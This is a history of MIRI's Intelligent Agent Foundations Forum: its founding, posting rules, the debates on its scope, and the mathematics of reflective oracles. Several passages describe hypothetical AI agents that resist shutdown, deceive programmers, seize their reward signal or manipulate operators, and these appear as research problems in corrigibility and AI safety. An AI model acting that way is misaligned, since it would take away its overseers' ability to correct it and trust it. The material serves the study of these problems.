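# The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and its move to the Alignment Forum

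## MIRI's research programme and where it was discussed before 2014

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum was a website for mathematical research on how an idealized agent (a system that chooses actions to pursue goals) should reason, decide and accept correction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, opened it to invited members in 2014 and launched it publicly in March 2015. Anyone could read the site, but MIRI restricted who could post. In October 2018, the AI Alignment Forum, built by the team behind the group blog LessWrong, replaced it and took over its posts.

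MIRI gives the year of its founding as 2000, but the research that filled the forum became its main business only in 2013. That April, MIRI (2013) said its comparative advantage lay in technical research, because strategic studies of AI risk were hard to buy and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had done more than anyone on the technical side. According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), the organisation began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher and had four by March 2015, after Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined in April 2014 and Patrick LaVictoire in March 2015. Donors gave about $1.24 million in 2014, and the researchers produced 14 papers and technical reports.

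MIRI then called its subject "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's phrase for an AI that has goals good for humanity and keeps them as it becomes more capable. Edge's short profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* gives an example of what such work would need, a decision theory for agents that rewrite their own source code while their preferences stay stable.

"Agent foundations" is a later label. Soares and Fallenstein published MIRI's technical agenda in December 2014 under another title, and MIRI renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* in July 2016. According to a note added that month to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI wanted to distinguish this agenda from a new one on machine-learning systems. The new agenda was to take about half of MIRI's research time, according to its *New paper* (2016). Rob Bensinger of MIRI has given the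 same reason for the renaming and added that some people, perhaps the computer scientist Stuart Russell, thought the term was a better signpost for this kind of work. This second motive is probably the older one, since the forum had "Agent Foundations" in its name sixteen months before the agenda did. Bensinger also thought "agency foundations" would have been a better term, since the aim was to understand how reasoning, planning and optimization work, not to make the first advanced AI systems into agents with open-ended goals.

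### Why MIRI studied agents with unlimited computing power

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) begins its case with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that even extensive testing is not enough for a system smarter than its designers, and that someone must also be able to say exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it.

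MIRI's researchers took computer chess as their model for such an understanding. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfectly by searching the whole tree of moves and replies. No computer can finish that search, but game trees and backtracking gave programmers a method to approximate.

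In his July 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach*, Soares used the analogy to find research problems. He imagined a programmer with a computer the size of Jupiter and a very simple goal, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write that program, so something other than computing power is missing. MIRI picked the gaps exposed by such thought experiments that mathematical work could start on at once, that ordinary AI research seemed unlikely to address, and that no one could safely leave to a machine.

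Two existing theories showed how far a solution with unlimited computing power could go. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts a sequence of observations by treating every program that could have produced it as a hypothesis and giving a program of *n* bits the weight 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so that simple explanations count most. It is uncomputable, because no computer can run all programs to find out which ones fit. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter described in 2000, extends this method to choosing actions. At each step it picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the programs that fit its history so far. AIXI is also uncomputable, and it is outside the world it predicts, connected only by a channel for inputs and outputs.

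AIXI would be of little help in making diamonds. Its hypotheses are programs that output observations and rewards, and it does not examine their internal workings for carbon atoms. If it is given a reward signal for making diamonds, the best plan it finds may well be to take control of the signal.

In *New forum for MIRI research*, the LessWrong thread that announced the forum in March 2015, a critic argued that time spent on AIXI-like models was probably wasted. The critic expected real systems to be a hodge-podge of special techniques, and said theory had usually advanced alongside practice or behind it. Charles Babbage, for example, designed a general computing machine about a century before Alan Turing's theory of one. A MIRI researcher replied that safe AI with unlimited computing power was the easier problem, and that it was hard to say much about the harder problem before making progress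 on the easier one. Researchers could first design a safe system that used Solomonoff induction, then ask whether deep learning predicted well enough to replace the induction. This answer works only if the eventual systems have parts that play the roles the theory gives them, which neither side could know in 2015. The critic also expected human-level AI in 10 to 15 years and doubted that theory would be ready. The researcher thought that date fairly unlikely, but admitted to having no good way of producing half-solutions by then.

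### The six topics of the agenda

Research on realistic world-models starts from AIXI's separation from its environment. A physical agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it can destroy its own hardware and may meet other agents as complicated as itself. It also needs to identify the objects of its goal in its own model of the world. If a programmer defines diamond by the arrangement of carbon atoms and the agent later replaces its atomic physics with quantum mechanics, the agent needs a way to work out which features of the new model count as diamond.

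Decision theory is the study of which available action is best, given an agent's preferences and situation. The standard version, causal decision theory, compares the effects each action would cause, and its recommendations are odd when someone else can predict the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor presents an agent with an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. Because the contents are already fixed, the agent should take both boxes according to causal decision theory, but agents who do so find the closed one empty. Many philosophers defend that choice, but MIRI's researchers counted the poor result against the theory. Blackmail is a similar problem. Once a threat has arrived, paying may do the agent less harm than refusing, but predictably paying invites threats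 that a blackmailer would have no reason to send to an agent that predictably refuses.

Wei Dai, a regular writer on LessWrong, proposed an alternative in 2009 that became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent that follows it picks the best overall policy, a complete rule from possible observations to actions, and then acts on that rule whatever it observes. The first version still compared single actions; Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the change to whole policies to February 2010. Such an agent leaves the open box and refuses the blackmailer, because those policies do best when others can foresee them. Comparing policies is difficult because a deterministic program takes only one action, so ranking the alternatives requires saying what would happen if the program did something it does not do. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an agent that plays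 the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If one cooperates, the other must too. It is less clear what follows if the copy runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or matches the agent only 98% of the time.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, it is easy to write a program that computes the digits of pi, but nobody can run it long enough to reach digit number 10<sup>100</sup>. According to MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, a sensible reasoner would assign a probability of roughly 10% to that digit being a 7. Standard probability theory would require the probability to be 0 or 1, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

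Self-trust, which Soares and Fallenstein call "Vingean reflection" after the novelist Vernor Vinge, concerns an agent that builds or becomes a smarter successor. The agent cannot check each of the successor's future decisions in advance, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general, but Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this. Under the theorem, a formal system of arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only if it can already prove the statement itself. Suppose an agent acts only on proofs and wants a successor that uses the same proof system. It would like to prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. It can prove this for a given action only if it can already prove that action safe, so it cannot obtain the general guarantee. *Welcome, new contributors!*, a 2015 post that introduced the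 forum, mentions that one way round the obstacle creates a further problem by leaving agents free to put off an action for ever.

A corrigible AI system does not resist correction or shutdown. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist, because it can't pursue them once it has been switched off. Soares and Fallenstein use a shutdown button as their toy problem. An agent has a reason to guard the button if pressing it lowers the agent's utility, and a reason to press it if that raises its utility. They look for preferences that make the agent shut down when asked without giving it a reason to influence whether it is asked. An agent that tries to deceive its programmers and fails is not corrigible in their sense, because they want a way of reasoning that produces no incentive to deceive.

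The last topic, value learning, concerns how a system could acquire goals that nobody can write out in full. The natural method seems to be learning from examples, which can leave the intended goal ambiguous. Given many scenes of happy people labelled "good" and suffering people labelled "bad", a system might adopt the simplest rule that fits and build human-shaped puppets that imitate happiness. Soares and Fallenstein wanted systems that would notice such ambiguities and ask about them. They argued that intelligence alone would not solve the problem, since people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraceptives.

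### Where the discussion took place

Much of the early work on decision theory appeared on LessWrong, where Wei Dai published the posts that led to UDT. Some of the same people also talked on a closed email list called decision-theory-workshop. In April 2010 Gary Drescher sent the list a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent simulates the predictor, learns what it has done, treats the contents of the closed box as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this by general reasoning, so it leaves the closed box empty. A less powerful agent that could not run the simulation might have ended up with more money. Outsiders had no access to the problem until Vladimir Slepnev made it public on LessWrong in May 2011.

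In May 2014 a LessWrong user started a new email group for technical work on Friendly AI and announced it in *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI*. A reader pointed out that a similar list already existed, though it had gone dormant. The founder had never heard of it. When asked why the discussion should not stay on LessWrong, the founder replied that there had been little of it there lately, that technical posts would get lost among the rest, and that some potential contributors did not read the site. The founder also inferred from the votes on an earlier comment that at least five readers thought technical discussion did not belong there, but another user rejected that interpretation.

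Fallenstein, in *Welcome!*, the forum's first post, agreed that Friendly AI research had "never been entirely on topic" on LessWrong. The site's other subjects were also a problem. The launch announcement described academic researchers who followed a link to the decision theory posts and wondered why people on the same site were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. MIRI was partly responsible for the Harry Potter discussion, because Yudkowsky was writing a long work of fan fiction about the series, which MIRI counted as a "surprisingly effective outreach tool". The fan fiction drew some readers towards the research but apparently made it harder to present to professors.

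The two research staff MIRI hired in 2014 had both taken part in its in-person workshops. But MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) reports that newcomers found it hard to contribute, because they needed better tutorials and more time to think than a workshop allowed. MIRI therefore planned to reserve its research workshops mostly for veterans, and held only one in 2014. For everyone else, it supported local study groups called MIRIx, of which there were 14 by March 2015, and invited individual researchers to Berkeley for days or weeks at a time. Slepnev, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant were among the visitors that year.

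None of this gave the researchers a public place for unfinished work. Fallenstein wrote that MIRI had a number of results it had not yet written up, because a stand-alone report had to explain to unfamiliar readers why the question mattered, and that took longer than writing up the result.

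## How the forum was founded, who could post and what was on-topic, 2014–2015

Vladimir Slepnev, who had published Drescher's problem in 2011, was the first to push for a public website to replace the closed email list. Benja Fallenstein, Elliott Jin and Alice Monday wrote the code. Fallenstein welcomed the first members on 4 November 2014, before the site had a name, according to GreaterWrong (2014), an alternative interface to LessWrong that now also lists the forum's posts. The software was minimal, but it could display formulas written in LaTeX, the typesetting language most mathematicians use. The code was on GitHub for anyone who wanted to improve it.

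Everyone could read the site from the start, but only a few veterans of the email list could post. Fallenstein did not expect to accept contributions from outsiders before early 2015. Fallenstein hoped that people outside MIRI would write posts as well as its staff, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would find time for an occasional one while they worked on a series of introductory papers.

Fallenstein promised to write about four topics within two weeks:

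- A model of ideal reasoners that live in a world with other reasoners of the same kind. It would lead to a variant of AIXI that could reason about a world with other AIXIs in it. The original cannot do this, because all its hypotheses are computable programs and AIXI itself is uncomputable.
- Utility indifference, Stuart Armstrong's proposal to adjust an agent's utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone switches it off. Fallenstein had a formal model of the idea, a list of its problems, and a new variant that avoided those problems but might have others.
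- A proof that a version of UDT is optimal in a certain sense. For every decision theory there is some "fair" problem on which it fails, where "fair" means roughly that the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. But if a problem is provably fair, UDT succeeds on it once it can search through long enough proofs.
- A system that predicts what will happen in the world but has no incentive to manipulate its operators into being easier to predict. Fallenstein knew of some flaws in this idea and expected to find more.

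Fallenstein delivered the first of these on 15 November in *Topological truth predicates* (2014). Paul Christiano, who had worked on related problems with MIRI, replied that it was a nice model but that few people would be able to follow it in this form. He recalled a version that computer scientists would find easier, which he had discussed with Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked on with Jessica Taylor that April, after a MIRI workshop. He had only vaguely remembered it until he saw the post, and found it again by searching old emails. This useful idea had been in a few people's email for a year and a half, and Fallenstein, who was working on the same problem at MIRI, had not come across it. Daniel Dewey, another early member, asked for more detail on Christiano's version, and Fallenstein answered Christiano with a separate post.

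Most exchanges were slower. One of the first members warned that mathematical discussions lack the fast back-and-forth of most forums and mailing lists, because a proposal takes longer to write, read and digest. The member also asked the others not to give up too soon if nobody seemed to be reading.

### The name

In December 2014 Rob Bensinger asked LessWrong's readers, in *A forum for researchers to publicly discuss safety issues in advanced AI*, for help naming the forum. MIRI had seven candidates, including Forum for Exploratory Research in AI, Exploratory AI Research Forum, AI Foundations Forum and Reflective Agents Research Forum. The name eventually chosen, Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, was sixth on the list, among the "other name possibilities".

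Bensinger mainly wanted to know how the names would sound to people outside MIRI's circle. A graduate student in theoretical computer science, for example, might think one of them would look bad in a bibliography or on a CV. MIRI was also trying to avoid words such as "friendly" and "normative" because it feared they would confirm some people's impression that its staff thought of AI risk in anthropomorphic terms, hated AI and technology, or were moral philosophers.

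This ruled out the label "technical Friendly AI research", which Fallenstein had used for the site only a month earlier. Although the list of research topics had barely changed, by March 2015 the draft page for contributors described the subject as "robust and beneficial" AI systems. It also referred to a letter on research priorities from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Patrick LaVictoire's public introduction, *Welcome, new contributors!*, used the term "value alignment" for the problem of getting machines to pursue the goals their developers intended.

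### The launch

MIRI announced the launch on its blog on 18 March 2015. LaVictoire's announcement on LessWrong also said the launch was "today", but according to GreaterWrong (2015) the post appeared on 20 March at 00:35 UTC, which was still the afternoon of 19 March in California.

The stored dates of some posts on the forum are less reliable. GreaterWrong dates LaVictoire's introduction to 23 March, but MIRI's blog had already quoted it on 18 March. GreaterWrong also dates a summary of work on corrigibility to 24 March, two days after LaVictoire linked to it. These may be the dates of revisions, since LaVictoire changed the introduction after the launch.

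MIRI wrote that the forum had been "privately active for several months", though anyone with the address could read it and MIRI had simply not publicised it. The blog post listed eight of the forum's articles. Fallenstein had written three, including one on utility indifference and one on predictors that do not manipulate people, both among the four topics promised in November. Soares and LaVictoire had written one each. The other three came from Slepnev, Christiano and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, none of whom was on MIRI's full-time research staff, so a few outsiders were already contributing, as hoped. Over the next few days Taylor, Fallenstein and LaVictoire added three digests of earlier work for newcomers.

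### How an outsider could become a member

The organisers settled the rules only shortly before the launch, when they put a draft to the existing members. They had taken advice from David Zureick-Brown and Anton Geraschenko, the founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. The forum copied MathOverflow's system of tiers, in which users gain more powers as others vote for their contributions. A newcomer's first contribution was a title and a link to something published elsewhere, a format taken from Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers.

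The organisers also admired both sites' strict moderation, and saw no way to create a useful place on the internet without serious moderation. Their ideal was "a transparent box where high-quality conversation happens", with new people let in carefully.

Suppose a graduate student in logic wants the forum's members to read a post about corrigibility that she wrote on her own blog. She signs in with her Facebook account and submits the title and link. At first, only she and the members can see the entry. If no member likes it, it stays hidden from the public, and nobody has to write her a rejection.

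When a non-member submits a link, one Like from a member lets all members reply to it, but the public still cannot see it. The organisers added this step so that a member with something useful to say would not have to wait for a second person to approve the link. A second member's Like makes the link public. Likes from non-members do not count, so the person who submitted the link cannot make it public by asking friends outside the forum to Like it.

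She can also comment, but each comment needs two Likes before the public can see it. In the first days, a member commented on a newcomer's link that had passed the threshold, but readers who were not logged in could not see the newcomer's reply. The newcomer found this confusing and suspected that it would discourage others. One of the organisers agreed that it would be good to show such replies automatically.

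If the student submits a few good pieces of her own, the administrators make her a full member. She can then write posts on the forum itself, comment without waiting for approval, and like other people's contributions, which gives her a say in which newcomers' work the public sees. The draft did not fix the number of good pieces and left the decision to the administrators, whereas MathOverflow grants new powers at set vote scores. The administrators hoped to let members recommend people later.

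Under these rules a newcomer needed to publish somewhere else first. GreaterWrong has two links from the week of the launch that fit this pattern. On 19 March Vanessa Kosoy submitted a link to *Identity and quining in UDT* on LessWrong, and on 22 March Kaj Sotala submitted a link to a note on ShareLaTeX, a website for writing LaTeX documents, about an AI that can make clones of itself. LaVictoire, who was not a newcomer, also posted a link on 22 March, to a toy model of a corrigibility problem.

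The most awkward requirement was the Facebook account. The organisers had chosen Facebook because it was one of the simpler ways to keep out spambots, and they had little developer time for alternatives. A reader in Oxford objected that many productive people there had decided against having an account, including "Nick and Anders", presumably Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If so, Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* LaVictoire's introduction recommended to newcomers, could not have signed up in the ordinary way, although an administrator could presumably have invited him. The organisers agreed that adding Google login should be a high priority.

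### What members could write about

The draft sorted subjects into three grades:

- Definitely on-topic: the six topics of MIRI's agenda.
- Generally on-topic: mathematical groundwork for agents that modify themselves, abstract properties of goal systems, and theoretical or computational models of the agenda's topics that are simple enough to work with.
- Off-topic unless the author connected them to one of the subjects above: recent advances in AI and machine learning, existential risks, effective altruism (the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), human rationality, mathematical logic and the philosophy of mind.

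Mathematical logic was in the last group because the organisers were excluding logic studied for its own sake, though much of the forum's work depended on logic. A new theorem about Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the whole numbers, would have been on-topic only if it helped to explain how some agent reasons. LaVictoire's own *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, which GreaterWrong dates to 23 March, was on-topic because it met this condition.

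Discussions about the forum itself were usually off-topic too, but the organisers made an exception for the draft rules. They also planned a button for members to report anything off-topic.

The version LaVictoire published at the launch was stricter than the draft. It removed the exception for work connected to the agenda and added "anything that cannot (yet) be usefully formalized or modeled mathematically" to the end of the list of off-topic subjects. Moderators might close down discussion of anything on that list.

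In the launch thread, which eventually ran to 43 comments, LessWrong readers objected to the new item. One pointed out that it seemed to forbid discussing how to formalize something for the first time, including using informal examples to look for principles that someone could make precise later. The same reader thought it might encourage "cargo cult formalization", in which authors add mathematical notation to look rigorous without making their ideas any clearer. This was a serious problem for a forum on agent foundations. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of corrigibility, for example, so an author who wanted to propose one would have had to start informally.

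LaVictoire agreed, and said the aim was to keep out completely non-technical philosophizing while encouraging half-formalized ideas. One reader suggested an exception for posts about how to formalize an area. Another thought it would be simpler to ban such philosophizing explicitly, because the existing wording also seemed to exclude general AI designs that had no unified formal model yet, such as the open-source project OpenCog, even when there were experimental data to discuss.

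LaVictoire took the second suggestion. In the revised text of *Welcome, new contributors!*, the last item is "non-technical philosophizing". The revision also changed "recent advances" in AI and machine learning to "general advances" and restored the exception for work connected to a relevant topic. It allowed anything else "directly connected to MIRI's research mission", so moderators could accept good posts on unlisted subjects.

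Everything else could stay on LessWrong. One supporter of effective altruism took the risks of advanced AI seriously but doubted that MIRI's research could do much about them. This person asked where to send questions for MIRI now, and whether its staff had left LessWrong for good. The reply was that LessWrong was still a great place for such questions, and that the forum's more digestible work might appear there too.

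### The dispute over machine learning

Before the revision, the exclusion of AI and machine learning had started a longer argument. The reader who had brought up OpenCog found it absurd that a forum on AI safety listed AI as off-topic, called the forum an "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and promised not to take part. Another reader objected more mildly that the wording could put off AI researchers who cared about safety.

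LaVictoire replied that the forum had to focus on groundwork for safety research that would still hold for an AI smarter than humans, and that there were plenty of other places to discuss the latest techniques. The critic thought the two topics belonged together, because safety methods for very capable systems would come out of the work of building AI. The critic also thought there was no good place to discuss practical safety.

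Jessica Taylor, who was studying for a master's degree in AI while working for MIRI, clarified that a post giving reasons why deep learning systems can or cannot learn human values would be on-topic, but a post about how well deep learning does on standard tasks would not. Taylor had already written a post on the safety implications of statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule learned from examples will also work on new cases. LaVictoire's *Modeling goal stability in machine learning* was one of the eight articles on MIRI's launch list. So the forum was already publishing work on machine learning, and the March wording had made the rule look stricter than it was.

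The critic's main example was recommendation systems at Google and Facebook, which the critic said showed whisky adverts to alcoholics. The critic argued that even a simple system that respected its creators' values would help people now, and that the work would probably teach researchers something about the larger problem. Taylor thought a small demonstration of this kind would also be on-topic, because it might expose the strengths and weaknesses of methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour. Taylor agreed that practical uses would bring more interest and money to AI safety, but did not see many such uses yet.

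Another reader suggested self-driving cars. A system trained to predict what a human driver would do will drive like a human, including making the same mistakes, and nobody can let it crash repeatedly to collect better data. This, too, is a problem of getting a machine to do what its designers want instead of what its training examples show.

The remaining disagreement was about where to start. The critic doubted that theory could run ahead of practice and described how the two usually help each other. For example, an engineer notices that a certain arrangement of feedback controls works well on standard problems, and a theorist then proves why and uses the proof to improve it. Another reader saw the same pattern in neural networks, which had been around for decades and improved whenever computers got faster. In that reader's view, good algorithms had not already existed before the hardware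 was ready. The critic therefore wanted MIRI to bring engineers and their projects into its research.

Taylor admitted to not knowing the history of engineering well, but doubted that practice would be enough in this case, because a method that works on today's systems may fail on much more capable ones. A system that learns from examples, for instance, may behave acceptably as long as new situations resemble the old ones. A far more capable system might have to make decisive choices in situations for which there are no training data, and its earlier good behaviour would be little evidence of how it would act in them.

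They also disagreed about AIXI. The critic thought it had shown that the theory of general intelligence is simple if computing power is unlimited, so everything difficult about AI lies in the practical details the theory leaves out. Taylor answered that an equally simple theory of Friendly AI would be very welcome, even if it were uncomputable. AIXI completely defines an agent that pursues reward, but nobody had an equally complete definition of a safe agent, even for a computer without limits, so the theory was one of the hard parts of safety research.

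Taylor also mentioned that AIXI had led to practical algorithms, one of which had learned to play Pac-Man. A reader replied that many algorithms could do that, and that AIXI was just a reformulation of reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. The critic added that the paper presenting the algorithm explains why it would not scale to problems as complex as those in the real world. Taylor had a better example in logical uncertainty, where Christiano had written about algorithms that a real computer could run. Taylor said that having the uncomputable theory first had helped.

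Taylor also answered the critic's most damaging point, that real systems would be a hodge-podge. Taylor argued that programmers can use a component without knowing how it works. If someone says a technique works, they must have some standard in mind, such as accurate predictions on new examples. Researchers can ask how to build a safe system from parts that meet this standard, and leave open whether the parts are neural networks or something else. Taylor conceded that such separations are never perfect, since programmers sometimes have to adapt their code to the hardware.

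This is a good answer as long as the standard covers everything that matters for safety. Accurate prediction might not be enough. Two systems could predict equally well on every test and still behave differently in an untested situation, and then the researchers would have to look inside them.

Another participant defended AIXI on different grounds, by quoting *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, an article by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, and Bill Hibbard. The article argues that AIXI is defined exactly enough for researchers to prove what such agents would do, even if nobody ever builds anything like it. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had shown that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take control of their own inputs to get the highest reward, much as rats in 1950s experiments stopped eating and kept pressing a lever that stimulated their brains. In 2012 Hibbard showed that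 an agent can avoid this if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and a utility function defined over its own model of the world, instead of a reward signal it could seize. Theorists had found both the problem and a possible fix without building anything, though the critic could still object that the fix might not carry over to a system with a different design.

The dispute was partly about when human-level AI would arrive. The critic expected it soon, and argued that a theory developed without regard to practice is useless until it is nearly complete. Another reader put the median date close to 2070, and said that Muehlhauser did too. The critic replied that in that case there was little to worry about, because by then people would have found ways to enhance their own intelligence and could keep up with the machines.

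Enhancing human intelligence was also the critic's alternative to MIRI's programme. The critic wanted researchers to use very capable but narrow AI systems to solve the engineering problems involved, and then enhance a large group of people at the same pace. The critic thought MIRI could contribute by studying how to confine a system that might be hostile, test how dangerous it is, and make sure it lacks the social skills to manipulate its operators. Taylor thought such work was probably useful and said that Armstrong was already doing some of it on the forum.

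Taylor had also considered using a "safe genie", an AI that carries out commands, to hold off other dangers and give people more time to work on the full problem. The critic rejected this at once because a genie is still an agent. The critic wanted only tools, which would have no goals of their own and could not act. People would be able to inspect a tool's internal workings while it ran.

Another reader doubted that a superintelligent tool would be any safer, because people might carry out a disastrous plan it recommended. The reader also argued that any system good enough to find such plans must search for outcomes that meet some standard, so in effect it has a goal, even if its designers never wrote one down. Fallenstein's article on predictors dealt with a simple case of this problem. A system that only makes predictions may still have a reason to influence people, because its predictions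 come true more often if people become easier to predict.

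## Reflective oracles: agents that predict each other

Solomonoff induction becomes accurate in the long run if a computable process produces the observations. This guarantee doesn't hold in a world that contains a Solomonoff predictor, because that world, like the predictor, is uncomputable. In *Forum Digest*, Jessica Taylor (posting as jessicata, 2015) gave this problem as the motive for the forum's work on reflective oracles.

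Fallenstein thought the problem was the ideal of a perfect Bayesian reasoner, which may not know which possible world it lives in but should know everything that happens in each one. If the world is a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, and the reasoner is a pattern in that grid, it has to work out the grid's whole future, including its own next move.

Extra computing power does not help. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, explain that a Solomonoff predictor must find the next bit under every hypothesis without getting stuck on those that run forever. To do this, it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given program will ever stop. But a halting oracle only handles programs that have no such oracle, so the predictor cannot use it to predict other predictors like itself.

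A weaker device might report the output of any program that stops, including programs that consult the device, and give an arbitrary answer for the rest. This fails too, because a short program can use the device to look up its own output and then return the opposite. The program always stops, so the device has to report its output correctly, but either answer would be wrong.

The same contradiction appears in the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match, while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with access to each other's source code. If the first chooses heads and the second predicts this, the second chooses tails. But if the first predicts that, it chooses tails too. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither ever finishes.

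Game theorists avoid the problem by letting players randomize. In the only Nash equilibrium of Matching Pennies (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone), both players choose heads half the time. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) objected that this theory needs a separate list of players, although real players are physical objects, just as rocks and clouds are. They wanted the same solution to work for programs that are ordinary parts of the world they reason about.

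### The definition

A reflective oracle *O* takes a program *M* and a rational number *p* between 0 and 1. The program may toss coins and may itself consult *O*. Roughly, the question is whether *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. If *M* is certain to stop and return 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

- If *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, *O* answers 1.
- If *M* returns 1 with probability less than *p*, *O* answers 0.
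- If the probability is exactly *p*, *O* may answer either way, and may choose at random.

Each call is a separate random event, even if a program repeats the same question.

The self-contradicting program is now *M* = 1 − *O*(*M*, ½). It queries the oracle on whether *M* returns 1 more than half the time, then returns the opposite of the answer. Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that *M* returns 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* were 0.3, *M* would return 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, and *q* would be 1. But if *q* were 1, *M* would always return 0, and *q* would have to be 0. Every value except ½ fails in this way. At *q* = ½, *M* returns 1 exactly half the time, so the third rule allows the oracle to answer 1 with probability ½.

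A program can still find another program's probability of returning 1 to any precision by querying the oracle about ½, then ¼ or ¾, and so on. It cannot confirm that the probability exactly equals a given rational number, because the oracle may randomize its answer when the two are equal.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

Consistent answers about one program do not guarantee consistent answers about all programs at once, because the programs' questions may refer to each other in endless loops. The existence proof treats an oracle as a point in an infinite-dimensional space. Each possible question has its own coordinate, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that the oracle answers 1.

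For any oracle *O*, let *f*(*O*) be the set of oracles whose answers would be true of programs that run with *O*. An oracle *O* is reflective if it belongs to *f*(*O*), meaning its answers are true of programs that consult it. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an oracle exists. The theorem requires the space of oracles to be convex and compact, each set *f*(*O*) to be non-empty, convex and compact, and the graph of *f* to be closed, meaning it contains its limit points.

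The self-contradicting program shows why the third rule matters. The only true answer is 1 if *q* is below one half and 0 if *q* is above it. At exactly one half, every probability from 0 to 1 is allowed. The graph of allowed answers therefore runs along the top, drops straight down at one half and continues along the bottom, so it must cross the diagonal where input and output are equal. If the oracle could not randomize, the graph would have a gap at the crossing point.

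### Matching Pennies in numbers

Kakutani's theorem is also a standard way to prove that Nash equilibria exist, and Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano showed that reflective oracles and Nash equilibria correspond exactly. Their agent chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, whose utilities *u*<sub>0</sub> and *u*<sub>1</sub> lie between 0 and 1. It cannot estimate these utilities by simulating the world, because the world may contain other agents that are simulating it. Instead it writes a program *E* that returns 1 with probability (*u*<sub>1</sub> − *u*<sub>0</sub> + 1)/2, which is more than one half exactly when action 1 is better. Without running *E*, the agent asks the oracle whether *E* returns 1 with probability greater than one half, and takes whichever action, 0 or 1, the oracle outputs.

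Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. Then *E* returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The oracle returns 0, so the agent takes the $20.

In Matching Pennies, let heads be action 1, and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Let *r* and *s* be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. Heads is worth *s* to the first player and tails is worth 1 − *s*, so the first player's program returns 1 with probability *s*. The second player wants the coins to differ, so the second player's program returns 1 with probability 1 − *r*.

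If *s* were 0.6, the oracle would have to answer 1 to the first player every time, so *r* would be 1. The second player's program would then return 1 with probability 0, so *s* would be 0, not 0.6. The only consistent values are *r* = *s* = ½. At these values both players are indifferent between their options, so the randomness comes from the oracle and not from any instruction to either player.

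The general theorem is that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows the rules on the questions they ask. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is also a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. Taylor's digest calls this a one-to-one correspondence, but Fallenstein had described it more accurately in November 2014 as many-to-one. Many oracles produce the same equilibrium because they can differ on questions unrelated to the game.

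### How the forum's members changed the result

The first version, in Fallenstein's post on topological truth predicates, used sentences of set theory in place of programs. Given two sentences that could not both be true, a function returned 0 if the first was true, 1 if the second was, and any value in between if neither was. Each sentence also had to meet a topological condition. Roughly, a sentence that was true under one assignment of values to the function had to stay true after small changes to those values. The proof assumed that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists.

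In the comments, Christiano gave a more accessible version that used Turing machines instead. His oracle would take a program and return a number close to the probability that the program returns 1. In the next post, Fallenstein adopted the programs and simplified the oracle so that it answered a yes-or-no question about a threshold *p*. The proof no longer needed formal logic. One reader thought the new post was only about halfway to something an amateur programmer would understand. Fallenstein agreed that more explanation would help, but was more worried about not getting new ideas out at all.

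The drawback of the simplification was that the new oracle gave useful answers only about programs that were certain to stop no matter which oracle they ran with, and answered "false" about everything else. Fallenstein thought a variant of AIXI would need this to filter out models of the world that run for ever.

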